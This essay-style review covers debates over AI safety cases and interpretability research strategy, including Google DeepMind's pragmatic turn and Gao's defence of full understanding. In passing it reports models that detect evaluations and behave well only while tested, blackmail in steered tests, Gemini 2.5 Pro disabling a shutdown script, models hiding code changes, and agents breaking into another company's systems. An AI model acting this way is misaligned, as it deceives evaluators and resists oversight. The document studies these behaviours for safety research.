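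The group also hoped that a safety case would help people with little in common to work together. They borrowed an idea from the historian of science Peter Galison, who studied how physicists and radio engineers cooperated on transmitters during the Second World War. Physicists saw a transmitter as an application of electrodynamics, engineers saw it as a way to get the right output from an input, and the government saw it as something needed to win the war. None of them had to adopt the others' view, but knowledge passed both ways, and the engineers' habit of thinking in inputs and outputs later influenced particle physics. A safety case could likewise give theorists questions to study, engineers something to build and regulators a standard to enforce. The most important weakness in the comparison is that physicists and engineers could switch a transmitter on and see whether it worked, while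 a safety case can't be tested so directly.

### Legible and oriented research

To work out how basic researchers might take part, the group asked whether their work was legible, meaning that applied scientists can readily see why it matters for safety, and whether it was oriented, meaning that the researchers are themselves addressing safety.

Much of mechanistic interpretability is both safety-oriented and legible to engineers, and the group expected its results to pass easily to people who build safety cases. Agent theory researchers are also openly concerned with safety, but their writing is largely opaque to engineers and has no connection to present-day systems, so the group recommended translating and condensing it.

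Some work in physics and neuroscience is neither. The group's example was computational mechanics, as it stood before outsiders showed its relevance to interpretability. This branch of physics studies what an observer has to remember about a process to predict it as well as possible. For example, if a signal of 0s and 1s never has two 1s in a row but is otherwise random, the next symbol after a 1 must be 0, and after a 0 it could be either, so the observer needs to remember only the last symbol. Language models learn to predict the next piece of text, so the theory suggests what a good model should keep track of, and interpretability researchers can look for that inside the model. The physicists who developed the theory weren't thinking about AI safety, and safety researchers had no reason to read their work. The group recommended looking for useful work in such fields and supporting the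 scientists who do it, but warned that poorly guided newcomers might make AI more capable without making it safer.

Orientation is close to Stokes's question about use, but he had no counterpart to legibility, which depends on the audience and not on the researcher's aims. The distinction is useful because a demand for an impact story tests both at once. When engineers can't see the relevance of a theorem in agent theory, the theorem may be hard to read, or it may not be relevant. Translation helps only if the problem is readability, which is what people assume when they call the work illegible.

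### Guidance from an argument nobody can write

The group stressed that nobody could yet make a safety case for a sufficiently advanced system and that strong ones were "hypothetical objects". They left the details of the safety cases that should inspire research to future work. It isn't clear how researchers can use an argument that doesn't exist to decide what to study.

An unfinished safety case can guide research if people write down as much of it as they can, much as an unwritten proof guides mathematicians once they know which lemmas it needs. The group planned to build on Geoffrey Irving's idea of safety case sketches, which lay out the argument and mark where knowledge is missing. The example of the two monitors is a small sketch of this kind. It requires a theory of when monitors fail together, which is a general question about how networks represent what they are doing, and someone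 could work on it for years out of curiosity alone.

A future safety case rules out almost no research unless someone has sketched it. Almost any discovery about neural networks might help somebody argue that one is safe, so a researcher could cite the safety case as her inspiration and carry on exactly as before. The sketch also has to specify the kind of argument, because different kinds call for different research. To argue that a model is incapable of serious harm, a developer needs tests that reliably bring out the most the model can do. To argue that people would stop the model if it tried to cause harm, she needs to know how monitors fail. Interpretability and perhaps agent theory matter most for arguing that the model can be trusted not to try.

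The group might have accepted this. They described the use as an inspiration rather than a recipe, expected some projects to become pure theory, and considered the freedom to follow one's curiosity a strength of basic science. This view is faithful to Stokes, but it gives a funder deciding which projects to refuse about as much guidance as Ngo's electricity comment did.

### Safety cases since 2024

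AI safety cases have since moved from proposals into company policy faster than the science behind them has matured. *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (Feakins, Habli and Morgan, 2026), by safety assurance researchers at the University of York, still described the debate as nascent and said its foundations needed rethinking.

In September 2026 OpenAI published guidelines for reinforcement learning, the stage of training in which a model learns from rewards. Two months earlier, its agents had broken into the systems of another AI company, Hugging Face. According to *How OpenAI plans to make training AI models safer in three key ways* in The Indian Express, OpenAI called safety cases "an aspirational north star" and acknowledged that it would be hard to make them as rigorous as those for aviation or nuclear power, because new complexity emerges at each level of capability. The guidelines cover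 only this stage of training, not the models' later use.

Most of what they recommend is careful engineering. Developers should attack their own containment systems to find the gaps, keep tamper-proof records of agents' activity, use a monitor that can pause a training run automatically, and penalise models that exploit flaws in their tests. But developers should also track whether models recognise that they are being tested, and how to know this reliably is a question for basic research. The commentator Zvi Mowshowitz, in *Astra 6.1 Pulled As Insufficiently Aligned*, wasn't sure the plan would be enough, but he thought that carrying it out fully would put developers far ahead of current practice.

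By November, safety cases were among the new requirements slowing OpenAI's model releases, according to its *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026). They had become part of the company's procedure, but a company can require a document called a safety case without having the science to make it rigorous. OpenAI had said in September that it did not yet have rigorous safety cases.

At the end of that month OpenAI proposed that all leading developers show they have sufficient safeguards before building more powerful systems. According to Anews' *OpenAI proposes limits on superintelligence to preserve human control* (2026), the first threshold would depend on whether developers can reliably monitor a model's behaviour. This is much narrower than a complete safety case, so it would give researchers better guidance. Someone who studies when a model's written reasoning leaves out what it is really doing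 can see at once how her question bears on the threshold. But companies would also be waiting for her answer so they could build the next model, and Bush thought that this kind of pressure for quick results would drive out basic research.

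## The split over interpretability in December 2025

In 2023 Rohin Shah argued that practical tasks keep interpretability researchers from fooling themselves. By the end of 2025 his colleagues on Google DeepMind's mechanistic interpretability team, which Neel Nanda leads, had built a research policy on this idea. *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability*, published at the start of December, announced that the team had stopped trying to reverse-engineer neural networks, that is, to work out nearly everything a network computes and how. The team would instead choose problems that matter for the safe arrival of artificial general intelligence (AGI), or AI that can do most intellectual work as well as people can, and measure its progress on tasks. It urged other researchers to do the same, and several replied within three weeks.

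### Why the team gave up on complete understanding

Nanda had already warned, in an 80,000 Hours interview with Rob Wiblin, that the field's most ambitious vision was "probably dead". There he also called himself a convert to probes, a "really simple, really boring technique". A probe is a small classifier that reads a model's internal activity to detect one thing, such as whether a user is asking for help with a weapon.

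The team gave several technical reasons for its pessimism. Superposition makes features hard to isolate, especially those spread over several layers. If a researcher disables one part of a network to study it, other parts may compensate, which makes the result misleading. Current models also write long chains of reasoning, choose their words partly at random and call outside tools, so researchers have far more to explain than a single prediction. Some groups had trained models from the start to be easier to understand, but the team saw no sign that their methods would become cheap enough for the most advanced systems.

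Partial understanding had meanwhile proved useful. The team thought that a network has some legible structure, which accounts for the main factors behind its behaviour, and a long tail of messy rules of thumb that also affect performance. Interpretability research had succeeded with the legible structure but made little progress on the rest.

Models had also begun to do things that safety researchers had previously only imagined, such as cheating on tasks or recognising when someone was testing them. Researchers had also become better at making "model organisms", which are models deliberately trained to have a bad property, such as a hidden goal. Because researchers already know what the property is, they can check whether a method for finding it works.

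The team wanted its work to be useful within about ten years, giving extra weight to the next two to five years in case AGI arrives by then. It argued that frequent feedback would help even if AGI were twenty years away, because long-term progress usually consists of shorter steps.

The team claimed that one more researcher would probably do more good with the pragmatic approach than with ambitious reverse-engineering, though it did not ask for the latter to stop. It reasoned that curiosity-driven work attracts too many people simply because they enjoy it. This is plausible, but it depends on how many people already follow each approach, which the team admitted was hard to tell.

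### What makes a good proxy task

People can easily fool themselves about whether their research is making progress. The team's remedy is the proxy task, a measurable task on today's models that stands in for a goal concerning future ones. A researcher starts from an impact story, picks an intermediate goal, which the team calls a North Star, and looks for a version of it that she can test now. One of the team's examples has three steps:

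1. The impact story is that people need to find out how well aligned future models are.
2. The North Star is to stop models from acting differently during tests.
3. The proxy task is to take a current model that acts differently during tests and suppress the difference.

A proxy task is good if succeeding at it would make the researcher believe she was closer to the North Star. Bayes' rule can be used to calculate how much a success should change her belief. Suppose, with invented numbers, that she gives a new lie detector a 20% chance of working on future models. If a detector that will work has a 90% chance of passing the proxy task, and one that won't has a 30% chance, a pass raises her estimate to 0.18 / (0.18 + 0.24), or about 43%. If a detector that won't work has an 80% chance of passing, a pass raises her estimate to only about 22%.

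The team's example of a poor proxy is a set of conversations in which models openly admit they are about to lie. A detector could score perfectly by spotting the admission and still miss strategic deception. Because any proxy can fail like this, the team wants researchers to keep looking for ways their proxies might diverge from the real goal.

A proxy task can also be a prediction about a model, with no practical value of its own. Members of the team had claimed, for example, that a single direction in a model's internal activity controls whether it refuses harmful requests. If so, the model should comply once someone removes that direction, which anyone with access to the model can test. In another case, researchers gave a model a hidden goal, and colleagues who didn't know the goal tried to discover it. The team admired this study but saw a weakness in it, because the colleagues had the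 training data. A small part of that data was obviously suspicious, so some of their solutions amounted to a clever text search.

### How long curiosity may lead

In what the team calls a focused project, the proxy task guides the research from the start. Helena Casademunt and Caden Juang, for instance, wanted to control what a model learns when every example in its training data contains a misleading cue. Their proxy task was to stop the model from learning the cue without changing the data. They dropped several methods before finding that they could do this by removing the unwanted concepts from the model's internal activity during training.

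In an exploratory project, researchers choose each next step out of curiosity, then check the result with a proxy task. Constantin Venhoff and Ivan Arcuschin wondered what a model learns from being trained to reason step by step. They compared a reasoning model with its base model and found that the two differed mainly at the start of certain sentences, such as those beginning with "Wait", where the reasoning model goes back to reconsider. When they supplied the "Wait" themselves, the base model backtracked fairly well.

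The researchers guessed that the base model could already backtrack but was bad at determining when to do it. They thought of a test only after making this guess. They built a hybrid in which the base model writes the text and the reasoning model occasionally signals the base model to backtrack. The hybrid recovered a substantial part of the reasoning model's performance.

The team wants exploration to start in a setting that seems important from several points of view, such as bad behaviour in a released model, and it holds work on toy networks to a higher standard. It advises researchers to set a time limit and stop every few days to ask what they have found. The team looks for signal within two weeks but accepts longer periods for slower kinds of research. If time runs out before a proxy task confirms the finding, it recommends at most one extension.

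The case for a short time limit depends on how early good research directions show promise. Suppose, with invented numbers, that 10% of directions are good and that a good one has a 30% chance of showing promise in any two weeks. A researcher who spends two weeks on each of 13 directions has a chance of 1 − 0.97^13, or about 33%, of seeing promise at least once. If she spends all 26 weeks on one direction, her chance is about 10%, because she has probably picked a bad one. But if good directions never show promise in their first ten weeks, she will find none of them under the two-week limit, while staying with one direction still gives her a chance of about 9%.

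Jack Lindsey, who leads a small interpretability team at Anthropic, puts fewer limits on his research. His team takes an interesting question and tries everything until it understands it. He finds objective tasks useful as a final check but not much help along the way. One project, led by Christina Lu, began with the vague question of what the "Assistant" character in a chatbot is. The researchers spent a month or two without a clear goal before they found a direction in the model's activity that seemed to correspond to the character. This eventually led to practical questions, such as whether holding the model to that direction makes it harder to manipulate.

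Google DeepMind concedes that this project might have gone nowhere if the researchers had looked for proxy tasks from the start. It exempts Lindsey's team from the usual limits because the team has very good judgement about what to pursue and early access to new models, where there is a lot to find. So the two-week limit seems to be advice for people with less access or less judgement, rather than a theory of how people make discoveries.

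### The tests that Claude Sonnet 4.5 recognised

The pragmatic team's main success story, which Nanda also used in his talk *Our Pivot To Pragmatic Interpretability* (2025), is Lindsey's work on Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5. According to Google DeepMind, the model's rate of misaligned behaviour on Anthropic's existing tests had unexpectedly dropped to 0%. But the model had become much better at recognising tests, and it was choosing the most ethical action to pass them.

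Lindsey's team wanted to see how the model would behave if it didn't recognise tests. Researchers can study this by steering the model. They run it on two contrasting prompts and take the difference v between the resulting patterns of internal activity. Then, while the model works on a test, they replace its activity h with h − αv, where α sets the strength of the steering. Steering with a vector for test recognition partly suppressed the recognition, and the rate of misaligned behaviour rose to about 8%. A vector from a single pair of prompts worked best, and sparse autoencoders, on which the field had spent years, did not beat it.

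The 8% appears to come from tests that Anthropic's *Claude Sonnet 4.5 system card* lists under blackmail and sabotage. It is not an estimate of how often the model misbehaves in ordinary use. Anthropic's report on a related model, Claude Haiku 4.5, quoted by Simon Willison, describes an expanded set of such tests as many similar variants of three extreme scenarios, involving blackmail, attempted murder and framing someone for a financial crime. Haiku 4.5 recognised these scenarios too, so Anthropic no longer trusted the set and did not report the full results. Transformer's *Claude Sonnet 4.5 knows when it’s being tested* gives a milder account of the steering, in which misaligned behaviour rose only "in some cases" and Sonnet 4.5 remained at least as aligned as earlier Claude models.

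It is also unclear what the steering changed. Several vectors stopped the model from mentioning that it was in a test but produced no blackmail. Perhaps the model still recognised the test and just didn't say so. Or perhaps the vector that did produce blackmail also had another effect, such as pushing the model towards bad behaviour. Google DeepMind raised this second possibility and doubted that it was the explanation, but the blackmail rate alone can't rule it out. Settling this would require finding out how the model represents being in a test, which is a question about mechanism.

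The team uses the suppression of test-awareness as its example of a focused project, yet Lindsey's work began when someone wondered what would happen if the model thought it was in real use. The team also points out that aiming for a higher blackmail rate would have been a mistake. Choosing vectors because they caused misbehaviour could have created the misbehaviour the researcher was trying to measure. The case is good evidence that modest understanding can be useful, but it supports free exploration at least as well as proxy tasks.

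Proxy tasks also become less informative over time. Anthropic later reported substantial progress on its original blackmail tests and turned to other failures, such as models altering records or hiding code changes. A low failure rate on an old test may mean that the model has improved, or only that it has learned to recognize the test.

### A year of sparse autoencoders

The team's main example of failure is its own work on sparse autoencoders, which took up much of 2024. The team hoped these networks would turn any of a model's internal activity into features that people could read. It measured success by how few features an autoencoder used at a time and how little the model's performance dropped when the autoencoder's reconstruction replaced the real activity.

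Suppose, using invented numbers, that a model's average prediction error is 3.0, and that it rises to 10.0 when researchers delete the activity in one layer and to 3.35 when they replace that activity with the autoencoder's reconstruction. The autoencoder has recovered (10.0 − 3.35) / (10.0 − 3.0), or 95%, of the lost performance. The team found designs that improved such scores, but it couldn't tell what the scores meant. A perfect score would have been ideal but seemed unrealistic, and nobody knew how small the error had to be for any purpose.

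The team learned more from testing autoencoders on tasks. It had predicted that a probe built from a few readable features would handle unfamiliar data better than an ordinary probe, but this was mostly false. Autoencoders also did poorly at making models forget dangerous knowledge. They were good at finding things that nobody had thought to look for, such as an internal signal for whether a model knows anything about a particular person. The team concluded that researchers who already know what they are looking for should build a dataset for it instead, and it gave autoencoders a lower priority.

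This is a convincing argument for testing methods on tasks, but not for distrusting curiosity. By its own account, the team had spent the year improving a metric, as engineers do, and the metric had no clear connection to a use or to a question about how models work. Better tests were also harder to find then, because the models of 2024 showed few of the behaviours the team now uses as proxies.

### Gao's defence of full understanding

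On 5 December, Leo Gao (2025) argued in *An Ambitious Vision for Interpretability* that researchers should keep trying to understand networks completely. Gao works on interpretability at OpenAI but was giving his own opinion. He thought advanced AI would look very different from current models, so researchers need knowledge that will still apply to it. He argued that the better they understand why a safety method works, the more likely it is to keep working, "or at least warn you before it fails." He compared the alternative to fixing broken software by switching settings at random until it runs.

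Steering against test-awareness is a good example of the problem. Engineers who know only that subtracting a vector works can't tell which change in the next model will stop it from working. If they knew how the model detects a test and how this affects its behaviour, they could check whether the next model uses the same mechanism.

Gao also argued that understanding helps when two explanations predict the same behaviour, as when a model might be scheming or might be harmless. Google DeepMind's counterexample was Gemini 2.5 Pro, which sometimes disabled a script that was about to shut it down, even after a request to allow the shutdown. The researchers read the model's written reasoning, which showed confusion about whether to finish its maths problems first. Once they stated in the prompt that shutdown took priority, the model always complied, and they did not need to look inside the network.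 But this method depends on the model writing its reasons down. A commenter replying to Gao argued that using any such signal to correct models also rewards them for hiding what it detects, and that deeper understanding may be harder to evade.

Gao agreed with the pragmatic team that research needs frequent feedback, but he wanted measures of whether an explanation is true. For instance, researchers can describe when they think a feature is active, replace its real activity with what the description predicts, and check whether the model performs worse. The strictest measures gave every existing method a score of zero, so researchers had to use weaker ones and tighten them over time.

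His evidence of progress was that circuits, the parts of a network that produce particular behaviours, had become much simpler. The best-known circuit of 2022, which picks a name in GPT-2 when a sentence mentions two people, has over two dozen attention heads, the parts that move information between words. Each head has 64 channels, so the circuit has more than 1,500 channels, and it leaves out the network's other main type of layer. Gao's group could explain behaviours of roughly similar complexity with about half a dozen channels and neurons.

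That comparison favours the new method, because the 2022 researchers studied an existing model, while Gao's group trained new ones to be easy to understand. *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits* (Gao et al., 2025) reports a fairer comparison. The group trained a model with most of its weights forced to zero, so that each part connects to few others, and compared it with an ordinary model that predicts text about equally well. For each of several simple tasks, they removed as much as they could from both models without losing the ability to do the task. The circuits left in the sparse model were about 16 times smaller on average.

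The researchers also checked that the circuits were responsible for the network's performance on the task. When they disabled only the circuit, performance fell severely. To test the circuit alone, they replaced the activity of the rest of the network with its average over all kinds of training text. Averaging over sentences from the task would have made this test easier to pass, because that average still contains hints, such as the fact that a name comes next.

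Later work applied the same approach to single weights. *Individual Parameters in Weight-Sparse Transformers Appear Interpretable* (2026) reports that a substantial fraction of the non-zero weights in such models can be explained individually, which is not true of ordinary models. This strengthens the evidence that sparsity makes networks easier to interpret, but it also shows how much harder it is to interpret the networks people use. Gao and colleagues had trained connections, called bridges, that translate between a sparse model and an existing ordinary one. Gao hoped that these might explain a small part of an existing model's behaviour. He also thought that researchers would learn how to understand GPT-2 from a fully understood copy of GPT-1, the first model in OpenAI's GPT series.

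One commenter on Gao's post thought full understanding was an impossible goal, because answering even one question about a model with certainty would require showing that no hidden structure in the network invalidates the answer. If Gao only wanted more reliable answers than pragmatic methods give, the commenter couldn't see why he called the work ambitious instead of pragmatic. But the commenter liked most of the projects and thought many of them were more likely to remain useful as AI changes. Gao granted that full understanding might not be possible but thought it was worth betting on.

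### Newton, Darwin and Galileo

Richard Ngo had defended curiosity in 2023 with the example of electricity. In a comment on the Google DeepMind post, he objected to its reasoning about theories of change, comparative advantage and work that pays off within ten years. He thought such reasoning steers people away from important discoveries, which often come from open-ended curiosity. He asked readers to imagine Newton or Darwin trying to predict how their theories would change the world before inventing them, and considering only plans that would work within ten years.

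Part of this objection is wrong. In exploratory projects the team lets researchers find a use after the discovery, and a correct prediction counts as a proxy task, so Newton could have passed by predicting the path of a comet. The time limit is harder to defend, since Darwin worked on his theory for about twenty years before publishing it. But Newton, Darwin and electricity are all examples chosen in hindsight.

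Shah replied that Ngo was leaving out the main disagreement. Many people believe that modest, incremental methods can substantially reduce the risk from AI, and Shah thought that the vast majority of progress comes from such methods. If he is right, steering researchers away from rare breakthroughs may be an acceptable downside.

Ngo then clarified that he wanted more work that could reveal something fundamental about intelligence and let people know in advance whether a safety method will succeed. He distinguished this from work with mainly political results, such as evidence that persuades governments, and from engineering that makes models better aligned. He counted ambitious interpretability as an attempt at the fundamental kind. He thought pragmatic interpretability was nominally engineering and could drift into producing evidence for politicians. He thought engineering might reduce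 the risk, but only if people got lucky, and that it could also do harm. Shah agreed that it could do harm but expected its overall effect to be clearly positive.

Another commenter said that curiosity had driven much of the progress in AI and asked whether it had therefore caused the danger. Ngo answered that early AI researchers had tried to understand thought, and that the field put this aside when it turned to making larger networks score better on measurable tasks. He admitted that such explanations are easy to invent afterwards.

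The Google DeepMind team had anticipated the worry about breakthroughs and thought it might be right. Its members disagreed about how much curiosity-driven work the field needs, but agreed that some researchers should do it.

At a workshop that month, David Bau, who runs an interpretability lab, recalled that the senators of Venice doubled Galileo's salary because his telescope revealed distant ships (*In Defense of Curiosity*, 2025). Galileo then pointed it at the sky, where there was nothing of practical interest to see, and found the moons of Jupiter. Bau thought AI deserved the same kind of attention, even without a practical reason, because it is a second example of intelligence besides the human mind.

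A reader objected that Galileo was not idly curious, since he hoped the telescope would help answer deep questions he had struggled with for years. Bau agreed and revised his text. The revision makes Galileo a better model for researchers, but it also weakens the contrast with planned research, because Galileo had a question and reason to think the telescope might answer it, even though he had no practical use in mind.

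### Training an AI to do the interpreting

On 18 December *Scalable End-to-End Interpretability* (2025) took a position between the pragmatic and ambitious visions. It credits the pragmatic side with insisting on measurable results and the ambitious side with recognising that networks build complicated behaviour from simpler parts. But it describes full understanding as very indirect and possibly out of reach, and proposes training another AI to do the interpreting.

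The trainers first need a task that an AI can do well only if it learns something about a network's internals, such as predicting what the network will do when someone alters its activity. They then train an assistant on a very large number of examples, designing it so that people can access what it has learned. In one such system, the Predictive Concept Decoder, an encoder turns the network's activity into a short list of concepts. A separate decoder receives only this list and answers questions about the network's behaviour. If its answers are right, the list must contain the relevant information.

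This approach gives frequent feedback, because people can check many of the answers, and it improves with more data and computing power. But the assistant is also a neural network, and it may understand the original network while people still don't. Its list of concepts could also mislead people if the encoder and decoder came to use a concept differently from what its human label suggests. To address these problems, the proposal suggests rewarding assistants for making testable claims and for helping people answer questions correctly.

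### How soon and how often to check

Nearly all of these positions answer yes to Stokes's question about use.

| | Seeks fundamental understanding | Has a use in view | Tested against a use |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Focused projects** | Sometimes | Yes | Throughout |
| **Exploratory projects** | Yes | Yes | After about two weeks |
| **Lindsey's explorations** | Yes | Yes | Usually at the end, perhaps after months |
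| **Gao's full understanding** | Yes | Yes | When the methods work on advanced models |
| **Ngo's scientific approach** | Yes | Yes | At no set time |
| **Trained AI assistants** | Partly | Yes | During training and use |

Focused projects are the hardest to place. Some seek general knowledge about networks, which puts them in Pasteur's quadrant, while others only need a method that works, which puts them in Edison's. Google DeepMind does not count the steering of Claude Sonnet 4.5 as interpretability, even though it involved the model's internals, because its purpose was to control the model rather than to understand it. Trained assistants are difficult to place for a different reason. Stokes was thinking of people who want to understand something, but with these assistants a machine may do most of the understanding.

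Gao belongs in Pasteur's quadrant as clearly as the exploratory projects do. He has two reasons for studying networks, and both concern safety. He wants to recognise a scheming model and to know when a safety method will fail. Ngo also considers use, since he judges research partly by whether it reliably reduces the danger from AI. Only Bau defends questions with no practical purpose, though his lab also works on detecting deception and helping people learn from AI.

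The disagreement is therefore mostly about how soon and how often researchers should check whether their work is useful. Gao constantly tests whether his explanations of a network are true, but a circuit can pass all of his tests and still not help anyone judge whether an advanced model is safe. The pragmatic team wants proxy tasks to test both truth and usefulness, and it thinks ambitious work should face the same tasks. Gao can reply that the main benefit he expects is a warning that a method is about to fail on a model nobody has built yet, and that no current task could show this benefit.

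A partial test of the benefit that Gao claims for understanding may still be possible. Researchers could use a mechanistic explanation to predict which changes to a model will stop a steering vector from working, then train the changed models and see whether the prediction holds. This would count as a proxy task by the pragmatic team's definition.

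## Proposals of 2026 to make interpretability use-inspired

The argument between pragmatic and ambitious interpretability reached the International Conference on Machine Learning (ICML), one of the main academic conferences on AI, when it met in Seoul in July 2026. Lee and Arcuschin Moreno, in *Workshop on Mechanistic Interpretability*, proposed a programme designed to encourage debate between the two approaches. The previous workshop, in 2025, had drawn more than 600 people. *Interpretability Should Prioritise Use-Inspired Basic Research for AI Safety*, a paper also listed by ICML, takes its answer to the debate directly from Stokes.

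### Understanding sought on practical problems

The abstract compares the dispute to one in the economics of innovation over how to balance basic and applied science. It describes pragmatic interpretability as incremental work with simple techniques, and ambitious interpretability as riskier work. The paper recommends Stokes's use-inspired basic research as a synthesis of the two.

The comparison with basic and applied science is loose, because Stokes classified research by its aims, which are separate from how simple a technique is or how risky a project is. Pasteur used little more than boiled broth and bent-necked flasks to test whether life arises spontaneously, and a company can take a huge risk on a product without wanting to learn anything general. Leo Gao's ambitious interpretability already meets Stokes's definition of use-inspired basic research.

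So the advice could change which behaviours someone like Gao studies first, but it can't be to find a use for his research. He might study how a released model recognises a safety test instead of how a specially trained model completes a simple piece of text. If a pragmatic researcher found that subtracting a vector suppresses this recognition, following the advice would mean investigating until she knew why the subtraction works.

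Ideally, she would gain a solution that generalises and whose limits people know. Knowing the limits can help even if the solution itself gets no better. Suppose, with invented numbers, that 70% of a model's false reports are about programming and 30% are about other work, and that a monitor catches 95% of the first group but only 40% of the second. Engineers who use the monitor everywhere catch 78.5% of all false reports (0.7 × 95% + 0.3 × 40%). If they know about the weakness, they can send the other work to human reviewers. If the reviewers catch 80% of the false reports in that work, the total rises to 90.5%.

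Engineers could find this weakness if they thought to test the monitor outside programming. An explanation of how the monitor works is more valuable for cases that nobody has thought to test, or that nobody can test yet because the model doesn't exist.

*Internal Causal Mechanisms Robustly Predict Language Model Out-of-Distribution Behaviors*, a paper at a 2025 workshop on actionable interpretability, provides some evidence that a model's internal mechanisms can help predict whether its answers will be correct on examples unlike those used to build the predictor. In tasks that involved manipulating symbols, retrieving knowledge and following instructions, the features that predicted correctness most robustly were those that played a distinctive causal role in the model's behaviour.

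An invented example shows why this might happen. Suppose a model answers questions about capital cities, and two features are active whenever it answers correctly. One is active when the question is short, and the other carries the country's name to the part of the network that produces the answer. If all the questions are short, both features predict success equally well. On long questions only the second still does, because the model needs the country's name to answer. Researchers can find out which feature the answer depends on by altering each one and seeing whether the answer changes.

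This study fits fairly comfortably in Pasteur's quadrant because its aims were both explanation and use. It investigated the general question of which internal facts are a reliable guide to behaviour, and it produced two methods for predicting a model's mistakes. It is also better evidence for the use-inspired approach than anecdotes about great scientists, since it compared causal features with others on the same tasks. But giving a wrong answer is different from lying, so a feature that predicts when a model will make a mistake may be of little use for predicting when it will deceive someone, especially if the model has learned to hide the difference.

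The ICML paper also makes the stronger claim that researchers who now concentrate on basic or applied work can innovate faster by moving towards use-inspired research. For the applied researcher, this depends on how long an explanation remains valid. Suppose she needs one month to find a fix by trial and error and must start again with every new model, while finding and explaining a fix takes four months but lets her reuse it on later models. The two strategies take the same time over four models, and explanation saves time from the fifth. If the explanation applies only to the first model, she has lost three months. Stokes's examples don't show which of these will happen with neural networks.

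Potts, in *Assessing skeptical views of interpretability research*, is more confident. He compares doing without theories of how models work to doing epidemiology without genetics, or structural engineering without models of wind shear. He writes that deep causal theories always lead to transformative hypotheses, techniques and products. "Always" is too strong, and the epidemiology example supports both sides. John Snow traced a cholera outbreak to a London water pump in 1854 without knowing what caused the disease, but knowing about the microbe would have helped people decide what else to do about cholera besides avoiding bad water. Potts also wants researchers to study problems that matter instead of toy problems chosen to show off a method, which is close to the ICML paper's advice.

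### What an explanation lets people do

Orgad and colleagues (2026) argue in *Interpretability Can Be Actionable* that the field should judge research by what its explanations enable people to do, as well as by how well it explains models. They think the field needs better evaluation criteria more than new methods.

They assess actionability on two dimensions, concreteness and validation. On a natural reading, concreteness is how clearly a finding points to a particular decision or intervention, and validation is whether anyone has shown that the action works. The finding that a certain layer stores facts about people isn't very concrete, because an engineer couldn't use it to decide what to do. The finding that changing certain weights will correct a false belief about one person is concrete, but it isn't validated until somebody changes the weights and checks that the model's other beliefs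 are intact.

A project can also be validated without being concrete. An engineer may have good evidence that a tool helps people spot errors in general, but not know which errors to use it for. Treating concreteness and validation as separate dimensions makes it easier to see what such a project still needs.

Unlike Stokes's questions about aims, this test is hard to apply before the research begins. A funder can ask for a concrete action in advance, but validation has to wait for results. Bohr's model of the atom would have scored badly on validation for many years. Orgad and her co-authors want actionability to be a core objective of the field, but they don't want to downplay exploratory research. A field can have an objective that some of its projects don't serve directly.

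The standard also requires the action to take place outside interpretability research, which may be too strict for early discoveries. When researchers found that networks seem to store more features than they have neurons, the people best placed to act on the finding were other interpretability researchers, who went on to build sparse autoencoders. Under this standard, the discovery would not count as useful until those tools were useful outside the field. A reviewer who applied the standard to each paper separately might have rejected the discovery and accepted a later application of it.

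One criterion on the checklist in *Interpretability Can Be Actionable* is that explanations should be useful to their target audience. The safety-case proposal of 2024 had included a similar question, whether engineers could see the relevance of a piece of theory. An explanation that helps another researcher may be useless to a regulator deciding whether a company can release a model.

Moshkovitz, Srinivas and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, a paper for the same conference, share the complaint but trace it to a different cause. They observe that explanations rarely influence how people work, and that people often generate an explanation and then discard it. This applies equally to feature attributions, which score how much each part of an input contributed to a model's output, and to sparse autoencoders. They support this with an analysis of recent papers from three major machine learning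 conferences (ICML, NeurIPS and ICLR) and a survey of people who work with explainable AI.

These proposals call for researchers to spend less time on ad hoc methods and more on foundational issues: unclear problem formulations, poorly specified evaluation objectives, and the lack of an established way to turn an explanation into a change in the system.

Suppose a hospital's model diagnoses pneumonia from X-rays, and an attribution method shows that the model relies on a label in the corner of each image. To use this finding, somebody has to decide whether the label is a legitimate clue and, if it isn't, have a way to make the model ignore it. Somebody must then check that the new model doesn't rely on the label indirectly, through a difference between two hospitals' machines. If the hospital has no procedure for any of these steps, a more accurate attribution method won't help much, because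 the doctor will read the explanation and carry on as before.

*Explainability Research Must Focus on Foundations rather than Ad hoc Methods* (Srinivas, 2026) calls for work on foundations that fits Stokes's category of use-inspired basic research, rather than pure basic research. Working out how people and models should exchange corrections is both a general problem and a practical one. Srinivas writes that the paper began with "XAI in action", a workshop he and several others organised at NeurIPS in 2023, so the interest in foundations grew out of an interest in use.

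The two position papers are mostly compatible, because nobody can validate an action properly until someone has specified the problem it is meant to solve. But people may discard explanations not only because they lack a procedure for acting on them, as Moshkovitz and her co-authors emphasise, but also because they have learned that the explanations are often wrong. If the explanations are often wrong, better procedures would do harm, because people would act on false explanations more often. The causal tests that ambitious researchers favour partly guard against this.

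### When the metric takes over

All of these proposals ask researchers to pursue understanding and use together. In *The Pragmatic Interpretability Trap*, a blogger writing as yogesh doubts that researchers can sustain this and worries that they will end up only trying to improve a metric. If an improved metric is the only progress other people can easily recognise, researchers stop treating "we learned something about the model" as a separate question and infer what they have learned from changes in the metric.

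*The pragmatic interpretability trap*, a version of the post on the Effective Altruism Forum, grants that the hybrid approach is appealing. Pure mechanistic interpretability may take a long time to produce benefits, and nobody can specify them in advance, so it is hard to defend when people expect dangerous AI soon. Under the hybrid approach, researchers keep using the field's tools, such as probes and steering vectors, and count a project as a success if a chosen measure improves.

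He thinks this comparison is lopsided. An interpretability researcher does the extra work of studying a model's internals, but reviewers compare her results with those of methods that treat the model as a black box and don't require that work. As a result, only research that beats the black-box methods survives, and that may not be the research that produces understanding.

The comparison with black-box methods is entirely fair for someone who only wants a safer model. If rewriting a prompt fixes the problem, they don't need a vector. The objection is serious because people also use this comparison to decide which research continues, and it doesn't measure what anyone has learned.

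The damage from this depends on the metric. Suppose, with invented numbers, that 20 out of 100 projects produce real understanding of a model. The researchers on those projects spend time explaining things and have less time to improve their scores, so on familiar cases only 15% of their projects beat the black-box methods, compared with 30% of the other 80. On unfamiliar cases, their methods still work, while most of the others fail.

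| | Projects | Beat the black-box methods on familiar cases | Beat them on unfamiliar cases |
|---|---|---|---|
| **With understanding** | 20 | 3 | 3 |
| **Without understanding** | 80 | 24 | 4 |
| **Share of successes with understanding** | | 11% | 43% |

Understanding is rarer among the surviving projects than among the original ones when projects are judged on familiar cases, but more than twice as common when they are judged on unfamiliar cases. A metric doesn't have to crowd out understanding if it measures something that is hard to achieve without understanding. The 2025 study of causal features suggests that performance on unfamiliar examples may meet this condition.

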